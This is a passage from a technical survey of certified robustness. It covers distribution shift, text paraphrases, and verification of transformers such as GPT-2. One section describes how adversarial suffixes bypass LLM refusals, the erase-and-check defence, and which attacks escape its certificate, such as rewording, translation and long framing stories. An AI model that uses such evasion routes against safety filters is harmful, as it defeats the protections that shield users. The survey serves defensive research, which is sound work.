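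Sinha and colleagues avoid this mistake by assigning an infinite cost to any move that changes the label. The Lipschitz bound also holds under that rule. However, the certificate can't cover a new mix of classes, because turning some of the cats into dogs would have infinite cost.

### One random copy per image

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, adapted randomized smoothing to populations. Their classifier applies one random transformation to each image and answers once, without a vote. If the random parameters are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its accuracy on any population within distance ρ is lower by at most

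ψ(ρ) = 2Φ(ρ/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

The proof starts with an image and its shifted version, a distance d apart. The distributions of their random copies overlap except for a share ψ(d), so the probability of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d). Averaged over the population, the change in accuracy is at most ψ(ρ), because ψ is concave and the average distance is at most ρ. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and an average ℓ2 change of 0.14, accuracy can fall by at most 11 percentage points.

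The distance can also be defined on the parameters of a transformation, provided that the transformation is resolvable, in the sense used by TSS, and that applying it twice adds the parameters. Kumar and colleagues certified a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 this way for changes in hue, in colour balance, and in brightness and saturation. Each certificate used 100,000 samples and took about 25 seconds.

Their best results hold for shifts of any size:

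- **Hue, 87.9% certified accuracy.** The classifier rotates the hue by a random angle from the full circle. An image whose hue has already shifted then produces exactly the same cloud of copies as the original.
- **Colour balance, 87.1%.** The classifier keeps one randomly chosen colour channel, rescales it and discards the other two, so changes in the strength of the channels have no effect.

These guarantees are strong, but the defence gets them by discarding the information that the shift would corrupt. This works well on CIFAR-10, where shape usually identifies the object, but it would work poorly for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

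The distance between an old image and a new one is infinite if no hue rotation turns the old one into the new one, so the method doesn't cover images that differ in any other way. Kumar and colleagues say that shifts in weather, facial expressions and user preferences would need other distances.

### Bounding a network from its error rate alone

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which compares how often each input occurs in the two populations:

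H² = 1 − ∫ √(p(x)·q(x)) dx,

where p and q are the densities of the old and the new population. The distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations with no inputs in common. For a network with error rate e, the error rate after a shift of at most ρ is no greater than

e + 2(1 − ρ²)·√(s·e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e), where s = ρ²(2 − ρ²),

as long as ρ² is at most 1 − √e. The quantity s also has a direct meaning. If a share s of the new population consists of inputs that never occurred before and the rest is unchanged, the distance is exactly ρ. For a network with a 5% error rate, the formula gives:

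| Hellinger distance ρ | Share of unseen inputs at that distance | Certified error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | at most 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | at most 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 17.2% | at most 36.9% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | at most 66.0% |

Changing the class mix from 90/10 to 80/20 also gives a distance of about 0.1. If the network made all its errors on the rarer class, that change would double its error rate to 10%, which is below the certified 12.9%. The bound is higher because it covers every shift of the same size, including one that makes the misclassified inputs 2.6 times as common and raises the error rate to exactly 12.9%. Tightening the bound would therefore require excluding some of these shifts.

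Because the calculation needs only the network's results on a test sample, it works for models of any size. Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99% confidence for two image models (EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10) and two language models (BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs). They also generated 100,000 random class mixes for CIFAR-10 and Yelp, and the measured error rates stayed clearly within the bounds.

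Two networks with the same error rate on the original data receive the same certificate, even if one performs far better on unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment by Weber and colleagues, the training digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and the network learned to classify them by colour. The researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. For a network with no errors on the original data, the certified error bound equals the share of swapped digits. The bound was tight here only because the network got nearly all of those digits wrong.

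The Hellinger distance also suits some shifts much better than others. It works when familiar inputs appear in new proportions, including changes in class proportions, which the label-preserving Wasserstein distance excludes. But if every photograph becomes slightly darker, the original and darkened populations may have almost no image in common. The Hellinger distance is then close to 1 and the certificate is useless, although the Wasserstein distance is small.

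Weber and colleagues report tighter bounds than those of Sinha and colleagues on two-dimensional synthetic data, where the shift moved every point by the same amount. For that shift, they could compute the distances used by both certificates exactly. But the two certificates' balls around the original population contain different shifts, so the result doesn't show that their Hellinger certificate is better in general.

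### Guarantees for sets of answers

Much of the work since 2025 certifies a set of answers instead of a single one. Conformal prediction gives each candidate answer a score for how badly it fits the input and returns every answer whose score is below a threshold. If 90% of the true answers in a calibration sample score below the threshold, the set will contain the true answer for about 90% of new inputs, as long as they come from the same population as the sample.

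*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends this to populations in which every score may change by up to ε and a share ρ of the cases may change arbitrarily. To keep 90% coverage with ε = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the user takes the 95th percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th and adds 0.1. If more than 10% of the cases may change arbitrarily, no percentile is high enough for this coverage.

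*When Environments Shift* (2026) applies the same correction to planning safe movements in changed surroundings. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) derives the special case in which every score moves by at most η and the threshold rises by η. These corrections are easy to compute for models of any size, but the prediction sets grow with the assumed shift and are of little use once they contain most of the possible answers.

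### Nobody knows the distance to a future population

Every certificate in this section depends on a value for ρ. An owner can choose one as a design target, as researchers do with ε for ℓp balls. But a person can judge whether ε = 8/255 is a small change by looking at a perturbed image, and has no similar way to judge whether a Hellinger distance of 0.2 to next year's road traffic is small.

Estimating the distance requires a sample from the new population, and even a large sample may not be enough. In the worst case, the Wasserstein distance between a population and a sample of N inputs shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/n), where n is the number of dimensions. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, which makes that factor 0.986, so 60,000 images are hardly better than one. Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow, which should make estimates better in practice,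 but using this in a proof requires a further assumption.

Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from data "largely an open problem". Any finite sample is at distance 1 from a continuous population, so comparing two samples directly gives no information.

Estimation is much easier when the shift has few parameters. For example, a fleet of cars can record how far each camera's colour balance has drifted. The average drift is an upper bound on the distance that Kumar and colleagues use, and a few thousand measurements are enough to estimate it well. The estimate is valid only if nothing else about the images has changed. It also describes only the population on the day of the measurements, which may have changed by next winter.

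### What unlabelled data can certify

Companies can often collect inputs from the new population long before anyone labels them. How useful these inputs are depends on what has changed.

If the proportions of the classes have changed but each class still looks the same, the owner can estimate the new proportions from the network's own predictions and reweight the old test results to match. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this on systems that may decline to answer. In its example, the share of requests outside the system's scope rises to 30%, and only 75.3% of the system's answers are correct. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restores accuracy on answered requests to 93.5%, but the system then answers only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it answers more requests but makes more mistakes.

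If the inputs have changed but the correct answer to each input has not, one can bound a network's error by looking for the most damaging labels that fit the evidence. Rosenfeld and Garg do this in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) by training a second network, the critic, to agree with the first on the old inputs and disagree with it on the new ones. Suppose the first network has a 5% error rate on the old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the old inputs and 20% of the new ones. Disagreement has risen by 17 points, so the first network's error rate on the new inputs is at most 22%, plus an allowance for sampling error.

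The bound holds only if the true labels produce no larger a difference than the critic does, which nobody can check without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular network fail. The bound can also be too low because training the critic optimises a substitute for the real objective. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that optimising the existing substitutes may not optimise the real objective, even with unlimited data.

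The algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) checks the new inputs before giving any guarantee. Their moments, such as averages and average squares, must match those of the training population. This limits how many inputs can be extreme. If a feature's average square is 4, for instance, its size can exceed 20 in at most 1% of inputs. Within the normal range, a polynomial approximates the network well enough for a proof. The guarantee covers only a network that the algorithm itself trains, so it can't be used to certify an existing model.

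If the correct answers change but the inputs don't, unlabelled data can't reveal the shift. For example, a bank's applicants may look the same as last year's, but more of them default because interest rates have risen. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the coverage that a conformal method loses and separates the loss due to changed inputs from the loss due to changed answers. Measuring the loss due to changed answers still requires labels from the new population.

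Even with labels, correcting for the shift can greatly reduce the number of requests the system answers. In *Available Guardrails*, fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3% after a 5% shift of this kind, but the system then answered only about half as many requests. After a 10% shift, it declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, and detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

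## Reworded text and altered prompts

A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases replace whole units, so a small ℓp ball around a sentence doesn't describe them. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" ask the same thing but share only the word "a".

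As with images, "same meaning" has no formal definition, and there are too many possible texts to test them all. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) estimates that there are about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models work with). Every certificate for text therefore starts with a list or rule that someone has chosen to define the allowed changes.

### Swapping words for listed synonyms

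The simplest set gives each word a fixed list of substitutes and lets the attacker choose from the lists at every position at once. For a sentence of N words, it is

S = { (w₁′, …, w_N′) : each w_i′ is w_i or one of its listed substitutes }.

*S-GBT* (2026) still uses this definition. Its lists contain each word's nearest neighbours among the vectors that represent words, up to a maximum distance.

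Suppose the lists for the sentence "The film was a slow but charming surprise" have two substitutes for "film", three each for "slow" and "charming", one for "surprise" and none for the other words. The set then contains 3 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 96 sentences, which is few enough to test them all. But a 32-word review in which half the words have four substitutes each and the rest have none has 5¹⁶ versions, or about 150 billion.

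In 2019, Robin Jia's group and Po-Sen Huang's group used interval bound propagation to avoid checking all 150 billion sentences individually. A text classifier first turns each word into a vector. At each position, the verifier finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate across the word and its substitutes, and these ranges form a box. The verifier then propagates the 32 boxes, one for each position, through the network.

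The boxes make the bounds less precise. Suppose "good" has the vector (0.8, 0.2), "fine" has (0.5, 0.4) and "great" has (1.0, 0.1), and the classifier adds the two coordinates to its score for a positive review. The three words contribute 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1. The box around them also contains (0.5, 0.1), which matches no word and contributes only 0.6. If the rest of the sentence contributes −0.7, the box gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the total score, although the true minimum is 0.2. Huang's group used the convex hull of the allowed inputs, which here gives the correct minimum contribution of 0.9.

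*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar et al., 2024) lists the networks in both studies at around 100,000 parameters. Both groups also trained with interval bounds, for the same reason as with images.

The certificate is useful only to the extent that the listed substitutes preserve the sentence's meaning. "Warm" can replace "hot" in "a hot day" but not in "a hot dog". The auto_LiRPA paper, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), follows Jia's group in filtering substitutes with a language model. It drops a substitute if the sentence's log-likelihood falls by more than 5, which makes the sentence more than about 150 times less probable. This removes odd sentences but not every change of meaning. Casadio and colleagues note that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another.

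### Voting over random edits

*SAFER* (2020) adapts randomized smoothing to synonym swaps. The classifier votes on many random copies of the text, each made by replacing every word with a random one from that word's list of similar words. Two synonyms have largely the same list, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the distribution of random copies.

If an attacker swaps four words, and each new word shares 98 of its 100 neighbours with the word it replaces, the distributions of random copies of the two sentences differ by 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. No class can gain or lose more than eight percentage points of the vote, so a lead of 16 points is enough for a certificate. The argument requires neighbourhoods of equal size. In the overview by Casadio and colleagues, this method handles a transformer with about 100 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the networks handled by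 the first interval methods. It uses 5,000 copies per text and has a 1% probability of error.

Substituting synonyms keeps the number of words fixed. Insertions and deletions change it, so they need a different vote, in which the defence deletes each token with probability q, much as random ablation hides pixels. Let s be the winning class's share of the vote.

- **Insertions.** If an attacker adds k tokens, the defence deletes all of them with probability qᵏ, and what remains follows the same distribution as copies of the original. The winner's share is therefore at least qᵏs.
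- **Deletions.** If an attacker removes k tokens, the defence would have deleted the same ones with probability qᵏ. The share of all other classes together can rise from 1 − s to at most (1 − s)/qᵏ.
- **Substitutions.** Each one is a deletion followed by an insertion, so the winner keeps at least qᵏ − (1 − s).

With q = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the winner keeps more than half the votes after any six insertions, 21 deletions or five substitutions. The limit for any mixture of these edits is also five, so the certificate covers an edit distance of five.

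Deleting 90% of the tokens leaves about 20 words of a 200-word text, so the method suits long inputs that repeat their message. Deleting only half the tokens (q = 0.5) leaves the network more text, but a 95% vote then no longer certifies the prediction against even one insertion.

In its survey of related work, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method that randomly deletes parts of prompts to defend large language models against added suffixes and other insertions. It also explains that voting over synonyms doesn't extend easily to arbitrary replacements, because random words from the whole vocabulary would destroy the sentence the network has to classify.

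### safeNLP: a box around rewritten sentences

Synonym lists and small edit distances leave out most paraphrases. Casadio and colleagues certify a classifier on boxes built from whole rewritten sentences. Their main example is a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, because new laws require it to answer truthfully. The dataset has 6,800 queries, including indirect ones such as "I'm a man, what about you?". A second dataset has 2,917 medical and other queries, because a chatbot may need to recognise medical questions to avoid answering them.

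The method has four steps:

1. Rewrite each sentence several times. Simple rules introduce typos, drop or repeat words and change verb tenses, while language models produce freer paraphrases.
2. Use an embedding network to turn each version into a vector, here a list of 30 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get nearby vectors.
3. Rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the vectors vary most, and find the smallest box that contains all versions of the sentence.
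4. Verify that a small classifier gives the right answer for every vector in the box.

The convex hull of the vectors would fit more closely, but the computation required grows as pᵐᐟ² for p points in m dimensions. For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or nearly five trillion. The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, with about 4,200 parameters. It correctly classified 93.6% of the robot test queries and 94.5% of the medical ones.

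VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark, introduced in 2024, uses this kind of problem. It was still in use in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and ACT, a tool from Sydney, among that year's entrants. The competition awards ten points for either a proof or a counterexample. A counterexample in safeNLP is a vector of 30 numbers, which may not be the embedding of any sentence.

### How many sentences the boxes contain

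A proof for a box is useful only if sentences people write fall inside it. To measure this, Casadio and colleagues generated new variants of the training sentences, 144,500 for the robot questions and 11,209 for the medical ones, and counted how many fell into at least one box. They compared the boxes around rewritten sentences with cubes around each original sentence and with one large box around the whole class, trimmed to exclude sentences from the other class.

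The table shows the share of boxes that two verifiers could prove for the classifier with ordinary training. ERAN is incomplete and Marabou complete.

| Data | Boxes | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | around word-level rewrites | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
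| Robot questions | one large box | 0.00% | not given | 50.91% |
| Medical queries | cubes, ±0.005 | 97.86% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | cubes, ±0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | around paraphrases | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical queries | one large box | 0.00% | not given | 37.13% |

The small cubes have the highest verification rates but are almost useless. The medical ones contained only ten of 11,209 variants, so most of these proofs cover little more than the sentence each cube was built around. Reporting only the 97.86% verification rate would make the results look better than they are.

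Boxes around rewritten sentences work better than cubes. For the robot questions, these boxes have about the same volume as the larger cubes, but Marabou verified more than six times as many of them, and they contained more variants. The shape of a box therefore matters as well as its size. Adversarial training inside these boxes made more of them verifiable.

The 47.67% includes variants in all the boxes, but Marabou proved fewer than one box in eight. If proved and unproved boxes contain variants at similar rates, only about 6% of the new variants fall into a proved box. For the medical paraphrases, the same estimate is about 18%. The new variants also came from the same training sentences as the boxes, through largely overlapping rules, so questions from real users may well fall inside the boxes less often.

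A box can also contain sentences it shouldn't. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a message in which a user said they liked chatting to humans and asked whether the chatbot was one. One rephrasing asked only whether the chatbot enjoys conversation. If the embedding network places both sentences in a proved box, the classifier is certain to misclassify the second as a question about identity. Nobody can list the sentences in a box to check for such cases, because the embedding network can't be run backwards.

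The proof also leaves out the embedding network, which is far larger than the classifier. A single typo could move a sentence's vector out of the box, where the certificate does not apply.

### Checking a prompt with parts erased

Large language models refuse many harmful requests, but attackers can sometimes get around these refusals by adding text to a prompt. The added text doesn't need to be subtle, so methods that assume small or meaning-preserving changes are poorly suited to such attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certified defence against them called erase-and-check.

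Erase-and-check relies on a safety filter, a separate classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. The method removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is the original prompt. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must flag the attacked version, whatever tokens were added. The filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts is therefore also the certified rate, which can be measured without running any attacks.

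Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, had a certified rate of 92% on 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller network that they trained for the task, reached 100% on 120 requests. Without erasing, an attack with 12 added tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero. Because DistilBERT's certified rate comes from only 120 requests, its true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% (at 95% confidence).

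The method also covers added tokens elsewhere in the prompt, but then it has to check many more versions. Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens, including the attacker's, and d is 20:

- **Tokens added at the end.** 21 checks.
- **One block added anywhere.** 611 checks.
- **Tokens scattered anywhere.** About 600 billion checks.

The results for DistilBERT on one graphics processor show where this becomes impractical. The third column is the share of safe prompts that the system let through.

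| Added tokens | Limit (d) | Safe prompts passed | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

Safe prompts need this separate test because the guarantee covers only harmful ones. A filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100%. Erasing words can also cause false alarms, since "How do I kill a Python process?" looks more harmful without its last two words. If a filter wrongly flagged one sequence in a thousand, independently each time, 611 checks would reject 46% of safe prompts. DistilBERT did far better, probably because its training data included shortened safe prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy and speed declined so much that Kumar and colleagues stopped at d = 12 for a block inserted anywhere in the prompt. ChatGPT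 generated the safe prompts, and borderline questions from real users may be harder to classify.

They also tested faster versions without a guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still caught more than 90% of attacked prompts at d = 20.

### What the filter's certificate leaves out

The guarantee holds only if erasing the right tokens leaves the original request. This condition defines the set of altered prompts exactly, but the set covers only some of the ways people alter prompts. An attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages isn't adding tokens to a prompt the filter already recognises, and one who surrounds it with a long story may add far more than 30 tokens.

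The certificate also applies only to the filter's decision, not to the language model's answer. This is enough when the filter flags a harmful prompt, because the system can refuse without running the model. If the filter passes a prompt, the certificate gives no information about what the model will write.

Certifying the answer itself is much harder. A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so changing one token affects the probabilities of all later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes this point about altered training data. It also explains that the usual definition of robustness is too strict for text because it treats every departure from the original answer as harmful. An answer that begins "Take" instead of "You" may be equally correct, but one that changes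 a dose from 2.2 to 2.3 grams may not be.

### Guarantees that allow some failures

A statistical certificate for a language model gives an upper bound on how often the model fails across a stated family of prompts, such as all versions of a question that a program can produce by adding random typos. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies individual questions this way. It measures the margin between the correct answer and the model's decision boundary on perturbed versions of a prompt, then applies standard inequalities to the results.

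Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of prompts that fail, meaning those with a margin of zero or less. If the margin has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the family, that share is at most σ²/μ². A mean of 3.2 standard deviations limits failures to about 10%, the failure ratio used in the paper's experiments. In practice, μ and σ are estimated from a sample, which adds some uncertainty.

Unmodified models could be certified on some tasks, but only to a limited extent. Correcting the average shift that the perturbations cause substantially raised the share of prompts certified. Accuracy on perturbed versions of certified prompts was close to 100%, so the guarantee is conservative.

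This is useful for ordinary users, who make typos more or less at random, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can keep trying. If 10% of the versions fail, ten random attempts find a failure 65% of the time. Related methods, such as the one in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), bound how often a model produces a rare unsafe output.

### Direct bounds on GPT-2

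Verifying the language model itself means bounding its attention layers. For each token, an attention head scores the other tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each score is a product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so the linear bounds that work for ReLU networks become loose. Huang, Wei and colleagues developed adjustable linear bounds for these products in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*.

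*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents the products as polynomials instead, and also uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Its example has three weights, with bounds of 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they don't prove that the first is always the largest. But the third weight is at least 0.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for the other two. The first takes at least 0.5 of that, so the second is at most 0.3, and the first is always larger than the second by at least 0.2.

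With these bounds, Zhang and colleagues certified properties of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They examined two first-layer attention heads that earlier researchers had identified as detecting repeated names. For one head, they proved that changing every input value by up to 0.0005 could not move the largest attention weight to a different token in any of the 60 test prompts. For the other head, they could prove this for only one prompt.

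The evidence for the whole-model results is weaker. To carry the bounds through many layers, the method approximates those layers with a linear function and adds an allowance for the error. A formula gives an allowance guaranteed to be large enough, but the team used a smaller one, which it estimated from samples and doubled for safety. Samples can miss the worst case, so this is not a proof, although a search through 450 cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no counterexample.

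A more basic problem is that the perturbation set contains no text except the original prompt, so it covers no change that a user could type. The set is an ℓ∞ ball around the vectors that represent the tokens, and by the team's own measurements, its typical radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token.

Wider balls would include other words but would be much harder to certify. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) compared such radii with the distances between synonyms in another type of language model. A radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms, and 0.005 reached more. A ball also allows every token to change at once, whereas swapping in a synonym changes one position, so the verifier has to account for many combinations that no rewording produces. The paper presents its radii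 as a rough guide, not as certificates against changed words.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a set based on real sentences. On BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, they enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence in one region. For the more stable of two attention heads, they could certify the main target of attention in 43% to 57% of cases. This region is closer to the boxes of Casadio and colleagues, but the certificate covers only a step inside the model, not its output.

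Other attempts verified smaller parts of a model or replaced the model with a simpler one. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds single attention heads of GPT-2 small on five prompts of about 20 tokens each. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, one of the VNN-COMP tools, to components of GPT-2. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) approximates a restricted kind of transformer with a simpler machine with a finite number of states, and tests that machine.

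*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a GPT-2-sized model and replaces one mechanism, which handles quotation marks, with a short program. It then proves properties of the new mechanism for a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. Unlike the balls, this list contains only real text, but the proofs don't extend to other prompts. The paper also states that the result doesn't verify the original GPT-2.

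Certifying larger models still takes a lot of computation, even with the tiny balls. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, each sample took Zhang and colleagues about 45 minutes. They certified 41.1% of cases, while their search for failures found none in 90.9%.

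## Threats with no usable certificate

A certificate needs an exact set of changed inputs, bounds tight enough to prove something about that set, and a computation that finishes. For each threat in this section, at least one is missing at realistic scale, although researchers have documented the failures well.

### Images that only have to look right

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which an attacker may submit any image, not just an altered version of a given one. A defender submits a model that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker wins if all the human judges see an obvious bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse. To keep models from always abstaining, the rules require them to label 80% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly.

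A certificate for "bird" would have to cover every image that all the judges would call a bird. People can decide whether any single image belongs to this set, but a verifier has to minimise the margin over the whole set without a formula that defines it.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack converts a photograph into a noisy version of the generator's internal code, and the generator then removes the noise in five steps. Before the first step and after each one, the attack shifts every value of the code by at most 0.1, in a direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. It uses only the target network's output probabilities and at most 720 queries per image. It reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained ImageNet models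 from 83.2% to 9.6%.

The altered pictures are almost as close to real photographs as the originals when measured by FID, a statistic that compares whole collections of images. But FID doesn't measure whether each picture still contains the original object. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger version, which cut accuracy to 5.5%, can introduce features of the wrong class.

This attack does have an exact set, because every shift is bounded. The obstacle is size, since a deterministic verifier would have to carry bounds through five rounds of a generator with hundreds of millions of parameters. The closest existing certificate applies randomized smoothing to a generator's latent code instead of the pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses it on bird-species classifiers, with noise of σ up to 0.3.

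That is probably too little noise for Stable Diffusion. Its latent code for a 224 × 224 image has 28 × 28 × 4 = 3,136 values with a standard deviation of about 1, so a shift of 0.1 in each has an ℓ2 norm of 5.6. Even a unanimous vote over 100,000 noisy copies certifies a radius of about 3.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. To cover one of the attack's six shifts, σ would have to be about 1.5, which is larger than the standard deviation of the values themselves.

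### Replacing the judge with a network

A narrower threat model keeps the original image x* and uses a network φ to measure how different another image looks:

S = { x : ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖₂ ≤ r }.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, published what they believe are the first certificates for such a set. They used LPIPS, a distance computed from the layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Their own classifier stores labelled vectors, called prototypes, and gives each image the label of the nearest one.

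The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let a be the distance from φ(x*) to the nearest prototype of the correct class and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving φ(x*) by r raises a by at most r and lowers b by at most r, so the prediction can't change if r < (b − a)/2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.2. The certificate doesn't require bounds for AlexNet, because the threat model and the classifier both use distances at its output.

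On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. An earlier network, adversarially trained against the same threat, kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack. But when Voráček and Hein attacked their classifier with ℓ∞ perturbations, its accuracy fell to 49% at a radius of 1/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

The proof is correct, but images that look identical to the original can lie outside the certified set. LPIPS is itself a neural network, and a change that nobody can see may greatly change the vector it computes. Mangal and colleagues warned of this kind of failure, arguing that an attacker might fool the network that measures similarity as well as the classifier.

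### LipSim: a similarity network with a Lipschitz bound

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, tried to make a measure of image similarity robust to attack. They started with DreamSim, a similarity network that matches human judgment unusually well. In the NIGHTS dataset, people see a reference image and two variations and choose the variation closer to the reference. DreamSim agrees with people on 96.2% of these choices, but on only 46.3% after an attack on the reference image with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

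LipSim imitates DreamSim with a network f whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A final step scales the output vector to length 1. The distance between two images is d(x, y) = 1 − ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product. If an attacker adds δ to x, then

|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| = |⟨f(x + δ) − f(x), f(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The first inequality holds because f(y) has length 1, and the second because f has Lipschitz constant 1. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1 can therefore change the distance by at most 0.1.

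A similar argument certifies a choice between two variations x₀ and x₁. If x₁ is closer to x, no change to x smaller than

R = (d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁)) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

can reverse the choice. With distances of 0.30 and 0.12, and vectors 0.6 apart, R is 0.18/0.6 = 0.3.

The scaling step keeps the Lipschitz constant at 1 only if the vector has length at least 1 before scaling, so LipSim abstains on shorter vectors. It never abstained on NIGHTS.

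The table compares LipSim with DreamSim and with an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text. That version comes from *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025).

| Similarity network | Agreement with people | Under attack, ℓ2 norm 3 | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.9% | no |
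| LipSim | 85.6% | 61.8% | yes |
| Robust CLIP | 91.0% | 79.7% | no |

The uncertified network does better on both measures. Croce and colleagues question whether LipSim is useful in practice, because it loses so much agreement with human judgments.

The proofs also cover only small changes. A version of LipSim trained for larger margins agreed with people on 82.9% of choices, and its certified scores were 66.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 44.9% at 72/255 and 23.5% at 108/255. A rule that always chose the first variation would be right about half the time, and no change to the reference image could affect its choice. Its certified score would therefore be about 50% at every radius, which is higher than LipSim's score at the two larger radii.

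### Why the match with people decides what the proof is worth

If the set S were built from LipSim's network f instead of LPIPS, it would contain every image within ℓ2 distance r of the original, because f has Lipschitz constant 1. A certificate for S would then imply an ordinary ℓ2 certificate, which the LPIPS result lacks.

But the Lipschitz bound works in one direction. It guarantees that images with nearly equal pixels get nearby vectors, and a network that gives every image the same vector satisfies it too. Two kinds of error remain possible:

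- **Different images get nearby vectors.** The set then contains pictures of other classes, and a certificate that the answer never changes would guarantee mistakes on them.
- **Similar images get distant vectors.** A photograph shifted by ten pixels looks the same to a person, but its pixel values differ a lot. If its vector falls outside S, the certificate doesn't cover it.

Only human judgements can show how often these errors occur. The usual evidence, from NIGHTS, is weaker than it appears because it tests only whether a network ranks two images correctly. A certificate needs a threshold r below which people always see the same object, and a network can rank well without having one. For example, it could put two photographs of the same dog in different poses as far apart as a photograph of the dog and one of a wolf. *CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that similarity metrics still do not fully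 reproduce human judgements for particular users or tasks.

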